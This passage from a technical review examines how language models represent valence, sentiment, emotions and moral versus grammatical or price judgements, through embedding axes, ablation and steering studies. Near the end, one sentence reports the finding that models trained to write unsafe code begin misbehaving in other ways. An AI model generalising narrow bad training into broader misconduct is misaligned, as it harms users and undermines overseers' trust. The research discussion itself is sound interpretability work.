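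An axis built from emotional passages therefore puts tens of thousands of separate words in roughly the right order, which is good evidence that the model has a general representation of valence. A correlation of 0.71 means the positions account for about half of the variation in the ratings. It doesn't show what accounts for the other half, but part of that is bound to be noise in the ratings and in the measurement.

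The correlation is weaker evidence about thick words than its size suggests. The human raters judged how positive each word was, so a model would score well by ranking "sunny" as high as "honest". A few hundred thick words also have little effect on a correlation over 44,728 words, so the correlation could stay high even if the direction ranked "cruel", "strict" and "reckless" badly.

### Personality adjectives

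Most words for people's characters are thick, meaning that they describe as well as evaluate, and personality psychologists have been collecting them since the 1930s. In *Deep Lexical Hypothesis*, Cutler and Condon (2022) analysed a standard list of 435 such adjectives with DeBERTa, a Microsoft model that fills in blanks in a text. They put each adjective, alongside two blanks for other qualities, in a sentence about how a speaker's friends describe the speaker. They then represented the adjective by the average of the model's vectors at the two blanks.

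It therefore represents the adjectives the model expects alongside "generous", and represents "generous" itself only indirectly. Baumgartner's sentences contain the same kind of information, and that information followed valence better than evaluation.

Cutler and Condon repeated the analysis with eight different sentences, including one about the speaker's arch-enemy, and seven of the eight gave much the same first three components. On average, the first component accounted for 20.0 per cent of the variance, and the next four for 12.6, 9.3, 5.4 and 4.5 per cent. The table gives the loadings of some of the adjectives in the main analysis. A loading is the correlation between a word and a component, so it behaves like a cosine, and its square is the share of the word's variance that the component accounts for.

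| Adjective | First component | Second component | Third component | Share on the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| generous | 0.80 | 0.11 | −0.21 | 64% |
| kind | 0.78 | −0.04 | −0.13 | 61% |
| intelligent | 0.77 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 59% |
| naive | 0.22 | 0.06 | −0.64 | 5% |
| decisive | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.68 | 2% |
| impetuous | −0.03 | 0.84 | −0.01 | under 1% |
| strict | −0.25 | −0.39 | 0.69 | 6% |
| boastful | −0.35 | 0.50 | −0.01 | 12% |

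Interpretations differ on whether the first component is general desirability. Cutler and Condon read it as affiliation, roughly how warm and agreeable someone is. Its eight strongest words include amiable, sincere, genial and courteous, and none of the eight is a criticism. *The general factor of personality (GFP) in natural language* (2025), which uses three sets of trait words, instead describes the general factor in language models as a continuum of socially desirable traits. It reports a correlation of 0.86 with the general factor in a well-known set of human ratings from the 1990s.

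The two readings are hard to separate because people like warmth. Words that differ in warmth and desirability help distinguish them, but the evidence from these words is mixed. *Intelligent* is a compliment that has little to do with warmth, yet it loads almost as strongly as *kind*, which supports the desirability reading. *Decisive* is also normally a compliment but barely loads, while *naive* is a criticism but has a small positive loading. Those two results fit the affiliation reading better. The component probably reflects both desirability and affiliation, so treating it as a pure good–bad axis would be a mistake.

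A weak match with desirability wouldn't mean that models lack the concept. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026), a study of how models answer personality questionnaires, language models rated 100 trait adjectives for desirability, and their ratings closely tracked human norms. However, the models could give these ratings without storing desirability along one direction.

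On either reading, four-fifths of the variance lies outside the first component. The next components look mostly descriptive. The second separates excitable, impetuous people from restrained ones. The third places "strict" and "decisive" at the same end, although "decisive" is usually praise and "strict" is often a complaint, so it seems to track firmness regardless of approval. The psychologist Dean Peabody designed sets of trait words to separate description from evaluation in this way. But this kind of analysis can only find components shared by many words, so an evaluative part specific to "generous" would be in the remaining variance, along with noise and the word's other peculiarities.

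The number of components also depends on the model. Cutler and Condon tried 17 other models, including one trained to detect toxic comments online, which produced only one factor. Training it to sort acceptable from unacceptable remarks may have reduced the other differences between traits. When they gave a multilingual model the adjectives in English and Spanish together, the largest component separated the two languages, much as the largest component in the invented model separated food from everything else. Affiliation was the second component.

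Finer groupings are even less dependable. Cutler and Condon found that their fourth and fifth components changed from one sentence to another, and *Machine learning methods fail to provide cohesive atheoretical construction of personality traits* (2025) reports that machine learning methods did not produce coherent traits from embeddings without a guiding theory. So there is little evidence for several separate evaluative axes among trait words, though the methods used so far were poorly suited to finding them.

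### Sense and use

An embedding matrix holds only one vector for "cold", even though the word is a criticism when it describes a person and not when it describes a morning. Cutler and Condon's sentences avoid this problem because they mention a personality, and the nearest neighbours of "cold" in their results were "aloof", "detached" and "unfriendly". Sun and colleagues passed words through several layers of the model, but without a sentence to show which sense was meant.

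The thing described also affects whether an adjective is evaluative. In Baumgartner's data, adjectives applied to people, animals or plants were more likely to be evaluative than those applied to objects, and the difference was clearest when the adjective was paired with a positive word. Someone who mentions "reckless socks" is probably commenting on whoever chose to wear them. A vector for an adjective by itself can't include this context, or show that the word is meant sarcastically, as when a diner calls a tiny tip generous.

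A word's position also doesn't show what the model does with it. Two of these studies changed vectors as well as measuring them. Kozlowski and colleagues moved words such as "winter", and Sun and colleagues steered Llama along their valence direction to make its writing more positive or more negative. Neither experiment tested how the model judges what someone has done. Even if "generous" lies close to "good" in the embedding matrix, the model might decide whether a particular gift was generous from the giver's wealth and motives, which it has to gather from the rest of the text.

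## Evidence from positive and negative text

The best-known sentiment direction in a language model comes from film reviews. Tigges and colleagues wrote short reviews from a template, such as "I thought this movie was horrible, I hated it", and used the hidden state at the adjective to find a direction from unfavourable reviews to favourable ones. When they removed that direction from a model reading real reviews, its accuracy fell most of the way to chance. Later work on everyday events and on emotions also finds a shared direction, but most of the difference between a positive text and its negative counterpart is not along that direction.

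### A direction from film reviews

Tigges and colleagues found the direction using difference of means, principal component analysis, a linear probe, k-means clustering and distributed alignment search. K-means clustering sorts the hidden states into two groups without labels and takes the line between their centres as the direction. Distributed alignment search swaps the parts of a positive and a negative review's hidden states that lie along a candidate direction, measures how much this changes the model's next-word prediction, and adjusts the direction to make the change as large as possible.

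In the first layer of GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, the cosine similarities between the five directions ranged from 0.73 to 0.99. They were lower in some newer models. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the work, reports values from 0.46 to 0.85 for Gemma 2B and as low as 0.30 for StableLM 3B.

The 2023 paper describes the training words as 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives, though its full list has 31 and 24. Sorting them takes some judgement, but the result is roughly this:

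| Kind of adjective | Examples | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Thin | good, great, excellent, decent, bad, terrible, awful, inferior | 34 |
| Thick or value-associated, but not moral | beautiful, charming, cheerful, boring, ugly, depressing | 19 |
| Able to express moral criticism | nasty, offensive | 2 |

The list doesn't include *cruel*, *generous*, *brave*, *honest* or *kind*. It does include *nasty* and *offensive*, which can condemn someone's conduct, but in these reviews they describe a film, so the list has no thick moral terms used to make moral judgments. The 30 adjectives that the researchers kept for testing come a little closer, with *lazy*, *helpful* and *vile*, but they also include *modern* and *ancient*, which are hardly evaluative.

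The list contains aesthetic thick words, and the direction seems to cover them. In GPT-2 small, clusters fitted to the training adjectives also sorted held-out adjectives correctly in most layers. The direction also extends to value-associated words. When Tigges and colleagues applied it to ordinary web text, the examples they chose included "a speedy recovery" and "a migraine". The direction therefore tracks valence, whether or not the model also represents praise and blame.

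A word's position along the good-versus-bad direction also depends on its context. In the sentence "You never fail", the word "fail" was on the negative side in the first layers and moved to the positive side a few layers later.

Tigges and colleagues tested whether Pythia 2.8B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, uses the direction when it classifies one-sentence film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They kept only sentences that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly, so its accuracy started at 100 per cent. Ablating the direction at every word and in every layer reduced this to 62 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the model lost 76 per cent of its above-chance accuracy. Ablating random directions changed accuracy by less than 1 per cent. On longer reviews from the film website IMDB, ablating the good-versus-bad direction reduced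 accuracy from 100 to 57 per cent. These results are strong evidence that the model uses the direction, though only for sentiment in film reviews.

That experiment used a direction found by alignment search, and simpler methods might not have done as well. In the smaller Pythia 1.4B, swapping the part of the activations along the alignment-search direction between a positive and a negative sentence reversed the model's answer 53.5 per cent of the time, compared with 17.4 per cent for the direction found by difference of means.

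The model also stores much of the sentiment at positions other than the words that express it. Ablating the direction only at commas reduced accuracy to 82 per cent, nearly half the effect of ablating it everywhere. In another experiment, the model read that one person loves parties and another hates them, and then predicted how one of them felt about an invitation. Information about each person's attitude collected at the comma after "parties", and attention heads carried it to the person's name when the name appeared again. Changing the hidden states at the punctuation marks affected the prediction about as much as changing them at the phrases (37 and 38 per cent). For thick words, this means that the model's evaluation of a cruel man may be easier to find at a later comma, or at the man's name, than at "cruel".

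Tigges and colleagues ask whether they found a universal sentiment direction or only what several directions have in common, and they suspect it could be split into more specific ones. In the published version, they let alignment search use two or three directions instead of one. This didn't help on new material. The effect on treebank sentences fell from 47 per cent with one direction to 36 per cent with three, which suggests that only one dimension carries over from one set of reviews to another. But the experiment couldn't have detected an evaluative part specific to "boring" or "charming", because such a part wouldn't carry over.

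### One event told sixteen ways

*Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses closely matched texts to measure how much of the difference between a positive and a negative text lies along a shared direction. Natural reviews are unsuitable for this because they also differ in topic and style. GPT-4o invented everyday events, each with a good and a bad outcome, and wrote each version eight times, once for each of four tones (formal, casual, enthusiastic and restrained) and four audiences (specialists, the general public, children and peers). In one example, a restaurant changes the time of a reservation and explains the change either well or so badly that people wait longer. After filtering, 221 events remained, for a total of 3,536 texts.

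The researchers ran these texts through three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma. For each event in each tone or for each audience, they subtracted the negative text's hidden state from the positive one's. They averaged these differences over 155 events to get a shared direction, then tested it on 33 events that they had held back. (They used the other 33 to choose the strength of a later steering experiment.)

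The average difference for the held-out events was closely aligned with the shared direction, with a cosine of 0.953 to 0.975. But the shared direction accounted for only 17.2 to 30.1 per cent of the squared length of individual differences, and removing it left a typical difference with 83 to 91 per cent of its original length.

The formula for the cosine of two averages explains how both results can be true. Here the averages cover different numbers of differences, n and m, so the formula becomes

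cosine = p / √[(p + (1 − p)/n) × (p + (1 − p)/m)]

where p is again the shared fraction of a single difference. The held-out average for tone covers 33 events in four tones, so n is 132, and the shared direction covers 155 events in eight versions, so m is 1,240. If every difference had its own independent residual, a shared fraction of 0.2 would give a cosine of 0.98. But different tellings of one event have a lot in common. If they counted as a single difference, n would be 33, m would be 155 and the cosine would be 0.93. The true figure should lie somewhere between the two.

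| Model | Hidden state | Shared fraction of single differences | Cosine of averages, measured | Cosine of averages, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | mean over the text | 0.188 | 0.962–0.969 | 0.93–0.98 |
| Mistral | mean over the text | 0.180 | 0.965–0.966 | 0.92–0.98 |
| Gemma | mean over the text | 0.172 | 0.963–0.968 | 0.92–0.98 |
| Llama | last token | 0.244 | 0.957–0.966 | 0.95–0.99 |
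| Mistral | last token | 0.192 | 0.953–0.960 | 0.93–0.98 |
| Gemma | last token | 0.301 | 0.975 | 0.96–0.99 |

Every measured cosine falls within its predicted range, so a modest common component and a lot of averaging are enough to explain the near-perfect agreement.

Part of the difference between good and bad texts that lies off the shared direction is systematic. Du and colleagues averaged these residuals for each tone and found that the residual from a new event was closest to its own tone's average more often than with shuffled labels. The same was true of audiences. Each difference compares two texts in the same tone, so a constant effect of formality would have cancelled out. The change from bad to good therefore differs somewhat between formal and casual writing. Tone and audience may not account for most of the residual, though, because the good and bad versions also differ in wording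 and in what happened, and these differences vary from event to event.

Du and colleagues also erased this structure selectively. For each model, they found the three dimensions that captured how the tones' average residuals differed and removed them from the residuals of new events. Their measures of tone fell to between 46 and 54 per cent of the original values, while removing three random dimensions had no effect. Removing the tone dimensions affected audience much less, and vice versa. The erasure necessarily left the shared direction intact, because the residuals are at right angles to it. Since the erasure took place in stored hidden states, it shows where the information is, but not whether a running model uses it.

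In a steering experiment, Du and colleagues prompted Llama to write a sentence about an event in one tone and added a direction for a different tone. Before adding this direction, they removed any part of it that lay along the shared sentiment direction. GPT-4o compared the steered sentences with several controls and judged the steered sentence closer to the intended tone in 92.8 per cent of 608 comparisons. Of the 152 steered sentences, 150 (98.7 per cent) kept the good or bad outcome specified in the prompt.

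Tone can therefore change a great deal while sentiment stays fixed. But the steering directions came from averaging positive and negative texts, so they represent tone in general. The experiment didn't test whether the part of the bad-to-good difference that is specific to each tone affects what the model writes.

If description affects thick words the way tone and subject matter affect these texts, the difference between "generous" and "cruel" might have only a fifth of its squared length along an axis shared with thin words, even when the average of 40 such pairs points almost the same way as the average of 40 thin pairs. This is only an analogy, because the texts are about things like a badly explained reservation, not about anyone's character, and a pair of words could share much more or less than a fifth. The results also show that systematic structure off the shared direction needn't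 be evaluative, since formality is not a kind of goodness. Enthusiasm is harder to classify, because enthusiastic praise is stronger than restrained praise.

### Valence among 171 emotions

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied how the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotions. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words and averaged its hidden states over the stories for each word. They then subtracted the mean across all the emotions from each average, which gave them one vector per emotion. They also removed from these vectors the main directions in which the model's hidden states vary across emotionally neutral texts.

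The first principal component of these vectors accounted for 26 per cent of their variance. It ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism, and it correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of pleasantness for the 45 emotions that had ratings. The second component accounted for 15 per cent and correlated at 0.66 with arousal. Valence is therefore the largest single difference among the emotions, but it leaves about three-quarters of the variance unexplained. With 1,200 stories per emotion, little of that remainder is likely to be due to chance, so most of it must be specific to the emotions or to the kinds of story the model writes about them.

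The vectors also formed groups. Fear was close to anxiety and sadness to grief, while anger and hostility belonged to another group. Several correlated axes would produce an uneven pattern like this. But fear and anger also differ in what provokes them and how people behave when they feel them, so the groups may reflect these descriptive differences rather than separate kinds of badness. Most emotion words are value-associated, though "hostile" is an exception.

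Sofroniew and colleagues then tested whether the vectors affect the model's choices. They asked Claude to choose between two activities at a time from a list of 64, and converted its choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity with an even chance of being chosen would have a 77 per cent chance after the first change and a 15 per cent chance after the second. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering correlated strongly (0.85) with how well each vector had predicted the model's preferences beforehand. The vectors clearly influence choices, but the experiment doesn't show that their valence is responsible, because hostility involves much more than unpleasantness.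 A change in preference is also not the same as a change in what the model represents as good.

### A valence axis from nine emotions

If valence is the largest difference among emotions, a few emotions should be enough to find it. Radwan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*, used nine, including joy, anger, fear and tenderness. They averaged a model's hidden states over about 50 short stories for each emotion and took the first principal component of the nine averages. In Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, this axis ranked a random positive film-review sentence above a random negative one 83 per cent of the time, although they had used no positive or negative labels to build it.

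They built the same axis in 14 models. Across six sizes of Qwen3, the axes had an average correlation of 0.995 over 15 pairs of models. Between families, the average was 0.585 over 48 pairs, which means that two axes typically share about a third of their variation. The comparison uses correlations rather than cosines because hidden states in different models have no coordinates in common. Three older, smaller models may partly explain the lower average between families, since the method found no clear valence axis in them. The average probably includes them, because pairing the six Qwen3 models with the other eight gives 48 pairs. Even so, a result about thick words in several sizes of one model would be weak evidence about other families.

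Removing the axis had very different effects in two experiments. Radwan and colleagues removed it from Qwen3-4B's stored hidden states and trained a new probe on what was left. The probe's score for sorting film reviews fell only from 0.909 to 0.907, where 0.5 is chance, so other directions contain almost all the same information. Radwan (2026), in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, removed the axis from every layer while the models were running. Accuracy on film reviews fell by 5.5 percentage points in Llama 3 8B, 15.8 in Qwen3 1.7B and 37.2 in Qwen3 8B, which dropped to chance. Removing random directions lowered accuracy by less than one point.

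The two results are compatible, because a probe can find information in directions that the model doesn't rely on. A probe might likewise find evaluative information in the residual of "cruel" that the model never uses.

Steering with the axis changed the sentiment of what Llama and Mistral models wrote, but it didn't work in Qwen or Gemma models, even though ablation had its largest effect in a Qwen model. When Radwan built the axis from the nine emotion words alone, it sorted film reviews no better than chance in Llama 3, and it needed about 20 passages per emotion to do noticeably better. A test that presented "cruel" and "generous" without a surrounding sentence might fail for the same reason.

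### Good news and bad news at different depths

All these studies look for a single scale from bad to good. Venkatesh (2026), in *Negative Before Positive*, argues that models process positive and negative text at different depths. The experiment used three small models from the Llama and Qwen families and 100 sets of prompts, each with a good, a bad and a neutral version. In one set, someone has just got into a PhD programme, been rejected from it, or received an email about it. Venkatesh copied hidden states from the good or bad version into the neutral one, one layer at a time, and measured how far this shifted the model's next-word predictions towards words like "congratulations" and away from words like "sorry".

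The effect of good news peaked between 53 and 66 per cent of the way through the layers, and the effect of bad news between 14 and 27 per cent. Venkatesh concludes that these are distinct processes and not two ends of a single axis. That would count against a two-ended scale at every layer, and it would make "generous minus cruel" a mixture of two processes that happen at different stages. Venkatesh also offers the simpler explanation that words like "rejected" and "failed" may be easy to recognise without much context.

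The measurement may also be flawed. The paper defines the peak as the layer with the maximum change in score, and a higher score means a more positive prediction. Copying in bad news should lower the score. If the calculation kept the minus sign, the "peak" for bad news would be the layer where copying lowered the score least, which could easily be an early layer where the bad news has had little effect.

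Venkatesh's steering results fit a two-ended scale better. Adding the good-news direction made 92 to 100 per cent of neutral prompts more positive, depending on the model, and subtracting it made 70 to 84 per cent of them more negative. The bad-news direction, which came from an earlier layer, had inconsistent effects, and in the Llama model its effect was reversed.

There is other evidence that the valence axis changes with depth. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis of 171 emotions in two open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. At its best layer, the first principal component correlated with human valence ratings at 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma, close to the figure for Claude. The correlation peaked before the halfway point in Gemma and then collapsed, while in Apertus it was near zero for the first half of the layers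 and then rose sharply. The valence direction also differed between layers. With stories that Apertus had written itself, the absolute cosine between the valence directions of any two of its layers never exceeded 0.49. Some of this may be noise, since there were only nine stories per emotion, but a comparison of thick and thin words would need to use the same layer for both.

Even within one layer, whether a model has one scale or two depends partly on how we describe it. Tigges and colleagues found a direction for emotionally charged words, whether positive or negative. We can describe a positive word as combining charge with goodness and a negative word as combining charge with badness, or we can say the model has separate positive and negative directions. The same vectors fit both descriptions. Subtracting "cruel" from "generous" can't show whether the two words lie in opposite directions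 from neutral, because it gives only the total difference between them. Comparing each word with a neutral one would show this, but the answer would depend on the choice of neutral word.

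## Evidence from sentences that vary two kinds of value independently

Different kinds of value often go together in ordinary text, so a direction found from such text may combine several kinds. Researchers can separate two of them by writing sentences in which the two vary independently, such as a kind act described in bad grammar and a cruel act described in good grammar. If a model represents moral and grammatical goodness along a single axis, making the act worse should also lower the model's rating of the grammar, an effect called leakage.

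Leakage is easier to detect than a shared axis, but either can occur without the other. A model might give a vicious sentence a low grammar rating only because it misinterpreted the question, and a model that has a shared axis might still rate grammar correctly by counting errors.

### Seventeen actions

In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya wrote sentences about 17 actions. Seven are good, such as donating a kidney to a stranger, seven are bad, such as selling counterfeit cancer medication, and three are neutral, such as taking the elevator. Each sentence has four versions, with no grammatical errors, one error, two or three errors, and four or more. The most garbled version of the kidney sentence is "I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes". A few versions change more than the grammar. For example, the most garbled sentence about an attack on a crowd adds the word "evilly".

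Two groups of 67 native English speakers rated these 68 sentences from −10 to +10, one group for morality and the other for grammar. The two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.05. As errors accumulated in the kidney sentence, its average grammar rating fell from 8.9 to −7.0, while its moral rating fell only from 9.1 to 8.7.

A second set of 68 sentences places the same actions beside objects at four price levels. For example, the kidney donor notices a nurse's watch, which ranges from a $25 Casio to a Patek Philippe. The researchers took the correct prices from retailers and did not ask people to estimate them, so we don't know whether people would also value a watch less if it appeared beside a crime.

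### Moral content affects grammar and price ratings

The researchers asked language models to rate the first set for morality and grammar, and the second for morality and economic value. All the models below rated morality much as people did, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.98, and neither grammar nor price had a noticeable effect on those ratings. Their grammar and price ratings varied much more between models. The table gives correlations, using the logarithm of the retail price. The last column uses each model's own moral ratings because the researchers didn't collect any from people for the second set.

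| Model | Grammar ratings with human grammar ratings | Grammar ratings with human moral ratings | Price ratings with retail price | Price ratings with model's moral ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.76 |
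| Mistral Small 24B | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.96 | −0.01 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.00 |

Qwen2.5 7B gave a grammar rating of −3.77 to a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning children at a rest stop. It gave 9.29 to a sentence about paying for clean water that contains an error ("my retirement saving"). Its price ratings followed morality far more closely than price, although it could roughly estimate what the objects cost. When it rated the objects by themselves, its ratings had a 0.78 correlation with retail price.

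The last three models in the table show almost no leakage, and one of them, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, is a fairly small open model. The two kinds of leakage don't always occur together. Qwen3 14B rated grammar almost as people did, but its price ratings followed morality. The difference may arise because the grammar prompt includes an instruction to consider the number of errors, which gives the model a procedure to follow. The price prompt is less clear, since its instruction is to "rate the sentence" for the value of the object in it.

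### How modest overlap can produce one-way leakage

The effects of grammar on moral ratings and of morality on grammar ratings depend partly on how much each kind of value varies. The two effects could therefore differ in size even if moral and grammatical goodness shared an axis.

Suppose that a sentence's hidden state contains its moral value M along one direction and its grammatical value G along another, and that the two directions have a cosine of 0.3. M and G are independent and vary equally, but the model represents moral differences five times as strongly. The sentence's positions along the two directions are then

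moral position = 5M + 0.3G

grammar position = G + 1.5M

The overlap between the moral and grammar directions is symmetric, but it affects positions along them very differently. The moral position correlates at nearly 1 with M and only 0.06 with G. The grammar position correlates at 0.83 with M and 0.55 with G, so it reflects morality more than grammar. The two positions correlate at 0.86 with each other, although the directions have a shared fraction of only 0.09.

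One-way leakage is therefore compatible with two mostly separate axes, as long as the model represents moral differences more strongly than grammatical ones. The test sentences may have contributed to this imbalance, because planning a massacre differs from donating a kidney far more than "donate" differs from "donated". Grammar also has little room to change the moral ratings of such extreme acts. Sentences with mild moral differences and severe grammatical ones might produce less lopsided leakage.

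### Positions along the internal directions

Cho and colleagues found the directions inside three open models using 48 contrasting pairs for each kind of value, separate from the test sentences. One moral pair contrasts smuggling clean water into a war zone with using a nuclear device to trigger a tsunami. Grammatical pairs differ by an error, and one economic pair contrasts a Fabergé egg with a plastic one. The researchers computed each direction as the difference of means at the last token, then measured where the test sentences fell along it.

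In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between moral and grammatical positions peaked at 0.75, in layer 21. As the invented example shows, this doesn't mean that the directions have a cosine of 0.75. The sign may also need checking, because the paper's appendix lists the ungrammatical sentences as the positive examples, while the main text lists the grammatical ones. If the appendix is right, the correlation is between good conduct and bad grammar.

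The published analyses of variance show how much of the variation in position comes from each source. These figures are for layers where the researchers found strong leakage:

| Model | Grammar direction: share due to morality | Grammar direction: share due to errors | Price direction: share due to morality | Price direction: share due to price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36% | 27% | 69% | 4% |
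| Gemma 2 9B | 15% | 50% | 40% | 16% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 6% | 69% | 65% | 6% |

Errors had much less effect on positions along the moral direction, accounting for under 1 per cent of the variation in Qwen, about 2 per cent in Gemma and 11 per cent in Mistral. The effects in Gemma and Mistral were statistically significant, so leakage inside the models is less strictly one-way than in their ratings.

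The price direction is harder to interpret. The researchers derived it from object names alone but applied it at the end of sentences that mention an object only in passing. The hidden state at that point may contain little about the object, in which case the direction would respond mainly to the action, even if the model represents price well elsewhere in the sentence.

The relationship between morality and price also changes sign with depth. In early layers, positions on the moral and price directions correlated at 0.25 to 0.37. In middle layers, the correlations fell to −0.47 in Gemma, −0.56 in Mistral and −0.80 in Qwen, so better conduct went with a lower position on the price direction. A shared good-bad axis should give a positive correlation. Qwen's price ratings did rise with morality, even though its middle-layer correlation was negative. The negative correlations might come from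 the material, which contrasts private islands and superyachts with things like camping tents, so the price direction may also represent luxury or greed.

The researchers couldn't inspect the hidden states of closed models such as GPT-3.5, so they also analysed an OpenAI embedding model, which turns a text into one vector. They built a moral direction from phrases such as "ethical" and "morally wrong", and a grammatical one from phrases such as "well written" and "ungrammatical". The two directions had a correlation of 0.58, while a control direction for physical movement had a correlation of 0.04 with each. This is the closest the study comes to comparing evaluative words. However, the phrase lists share some wording, such as the prefix "un-" in "unethical" and "ungrammatical", and averaging five or six phrases on each side makes the correlation higher than it would be for single pairs.

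### Reversing the moral direction

If a model represented moral and grammatical goodness along the same direction, interfering with that direction should damage both kinds of rating. Cho and colleagues tested this one layer at a time, using ordinary ablation, which removes each hidden state's component along the direction, and "double ablation", which subtracts that component twice and so reverses it.

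On a separate set of scenarios, ablating the moral direction in Qwen2.5 7B's middle layers reduced the correlation between its moral ratings and human ones from 0.92 to 0.68. Reversing the direction made grammar ratings more accurate and, in the best layer, raised the correlation between price ratings and retail prices from 0.20 to 0.55. Gemma and Mistral showed similar patterns. The researchers chose the best layer after seeing the results, so 0.55 is probably somewhat too high, but an improvement of any size is hard to reconcile with a single good-versus-bad direction for all three kinds of value.

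Reversal had more consistent effects than ordinary ablation, which suggests that a substantial part of the moral information affecting the price ratings lies outside the moral direction that the researchers found. Suppose that a fraction f of the leakage runs along that direction and that the effects add up. Removing the direction then leaves 1 − f of the original leakage, and reversing it leaves 1 − 2f, so reversal works better only when f is below two-thirds. With f at one half, for example, removal halves the leakage and reversal cancels it. If all the leakage ran along the direction, removal would stop it, and reversal would make immoral acts raise the price ratings.

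As expected, reversing the grammatical direction made grammar ratings less accurate, but it also made moral ratings slightly more accurate in some layers. Grammar may have a small but nonzero influence on moral judgement.

These results support partly overlapping axes that researchers can manipulate separately, and moral content has the stronger influence. They don't settle whether "cruel" and "wrong" differ from their opposites along the same direction, because both words express moral criticism and could share an axis completely even if grammar and price have their own.

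### Sentence probability and training

Leakage could have a simpler cause if the model judges grammar by how probable a sentence is. Ungrammatical sentences are improbable, and sentences about planning a massacre may be too. The model would then rate some immoral sentences as less grammatical without representing their badness. Sentences about the three neutral actions are probably the most likely of all, but they make up only 12 of the 68 sentences, so they would do little to expose the problem.

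*Value Entanglement* checks this with a partial correlation that holds sentence probability constant. The paper prints the result as .0491, which would mean that almost no relationship remains. This is probably a misprint for 0.491, since the paper attributes the leakage to moral content, but the difference is too important to assume so. Probability is a less obvious explanation for the price ratings, because the actions are the same at all four price levels.

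Cho and colleagues also compared the three open models with their base versions, which had been trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. Base models are poor at using rating scales, so the researchers compared only positions along the internal directions. All the base models showed some relationship between the kinds of value, so learning from text is enough to produce one.

Later training had little effect on the correlations in Qwen's middle layers, where the two versions differed by no more than 0.09. In Mistral, they differed by 1.07 for morality and grammar and by 1.31 for morality and price. Two correlations can differ by more than 1 only if they have opposite signs, so later training must have reversed both relationships in those layers. The researchers suggest that overlap between kinds of value may also help explain why models trained to do one bad thing, such as writing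 unsafe code, begin to misbehave in other ways.

### Pleasure, beauty and logical validity

Moral goodness and pleasantness are harder to separate than goodness and grammar. Leshinskaya and Chakroff tried to separate them in *Value as Semantic Embedding* (2023), using embeddings from GPT-3.5. They could distinguish both kinds of value from an unrelated control attribute, but not properly from each other. Their method gave "winning the lottery" a high moral value and "losing my wallet" a low one, although neither is a moral achievement or failing.

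This case shows that other kinds of value, here pleasantness, can affect moral judgement. It also suggests another explanation for the grammar and price results. The good acts in *Value Entanglement* save lives and the bad ones hurt people, so the "moral" direction could be partly a direction for pleasant and unpleasant events. Sentences about blameless misfortunes, such as an earthquake, would help show whether morality or pleasantness affects the grammar and price results. The word "cruel" has the same problem, because it both condemns someone and brings suffering to mind.

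Attractiveness can also affect judgements of character. *Beauty and the Bias* (2025) tested this in models that read images by making them choose between opposite traits for a person. In Qwen2, the average score for "trustworthy" over "untrustworthy" was 0.78 for the more attractive faces and 0.64 for the others. Of its 33 choices, 28 showed a significant effect in favour of attractiveness. The choice between "focused" and "cheating" hardly changed, with an average of 0.99 for both groups of faces.

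Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, applied a similar design to reasoning. They used 1,280 syllogisms, short arguments with two premises and a conclusion, and varied whether the argument was valid and whether its conclusion was true. Qwen2.5 32B labelled every valid argument with a true conclusion as valid, but only 61 per cent of those with a false one, a kind of mistake people also make.

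The directions for validity and plausibility had average cosines of 0.53 to 0.64 in the two main models. Steering with the plausibility direction changed judgements of validity, and vice versa. Across ten models, closer alignment between the two directions went with a stronger bias. But the validity direction had little alignment with a direction from harmful to harmless requests, and its cosines with that direction and with a control for word categories were all between −0.17 and 0.13. A valid argument and a harmless request are both good in a way, so a single direction for everything good should have produced clearer alignment.

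The experiment also shows why a model can give accurate ratings while its directions still overlap. When Bertolazzi and colleagues told the models to reason step by step, the bias in Qwen2.5 32B fell from 0.35 to 0.10, on a scale where 1 means plausibility completely determines the answer. But the two directions remained closely aligned. Newer models may likewise rate grammar correctly by checking the sentence for errors, so their accuracy doesn't prove they represent moral and grammatical value separately.

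### Does the word "good" explain the leakage?

Cho and colleagues suspected leakage because English uses "good" for deeds, meals and sentences alike, so a model that learns from text might represent these kinds of value similarly. They also note that later training often rewards a response without making clear what was good about it.

The base models' results fit the first idea, as does the evidence from Kozlowski and colleagues that semantic scales overlap in models much as they do in human ratings. But people also use "good" in all these ways, and morality barely affected their grammar ratings. The word's many uses might explain why the directions overlap, but they can't by themselves explain why some models fail to separate the judgements.

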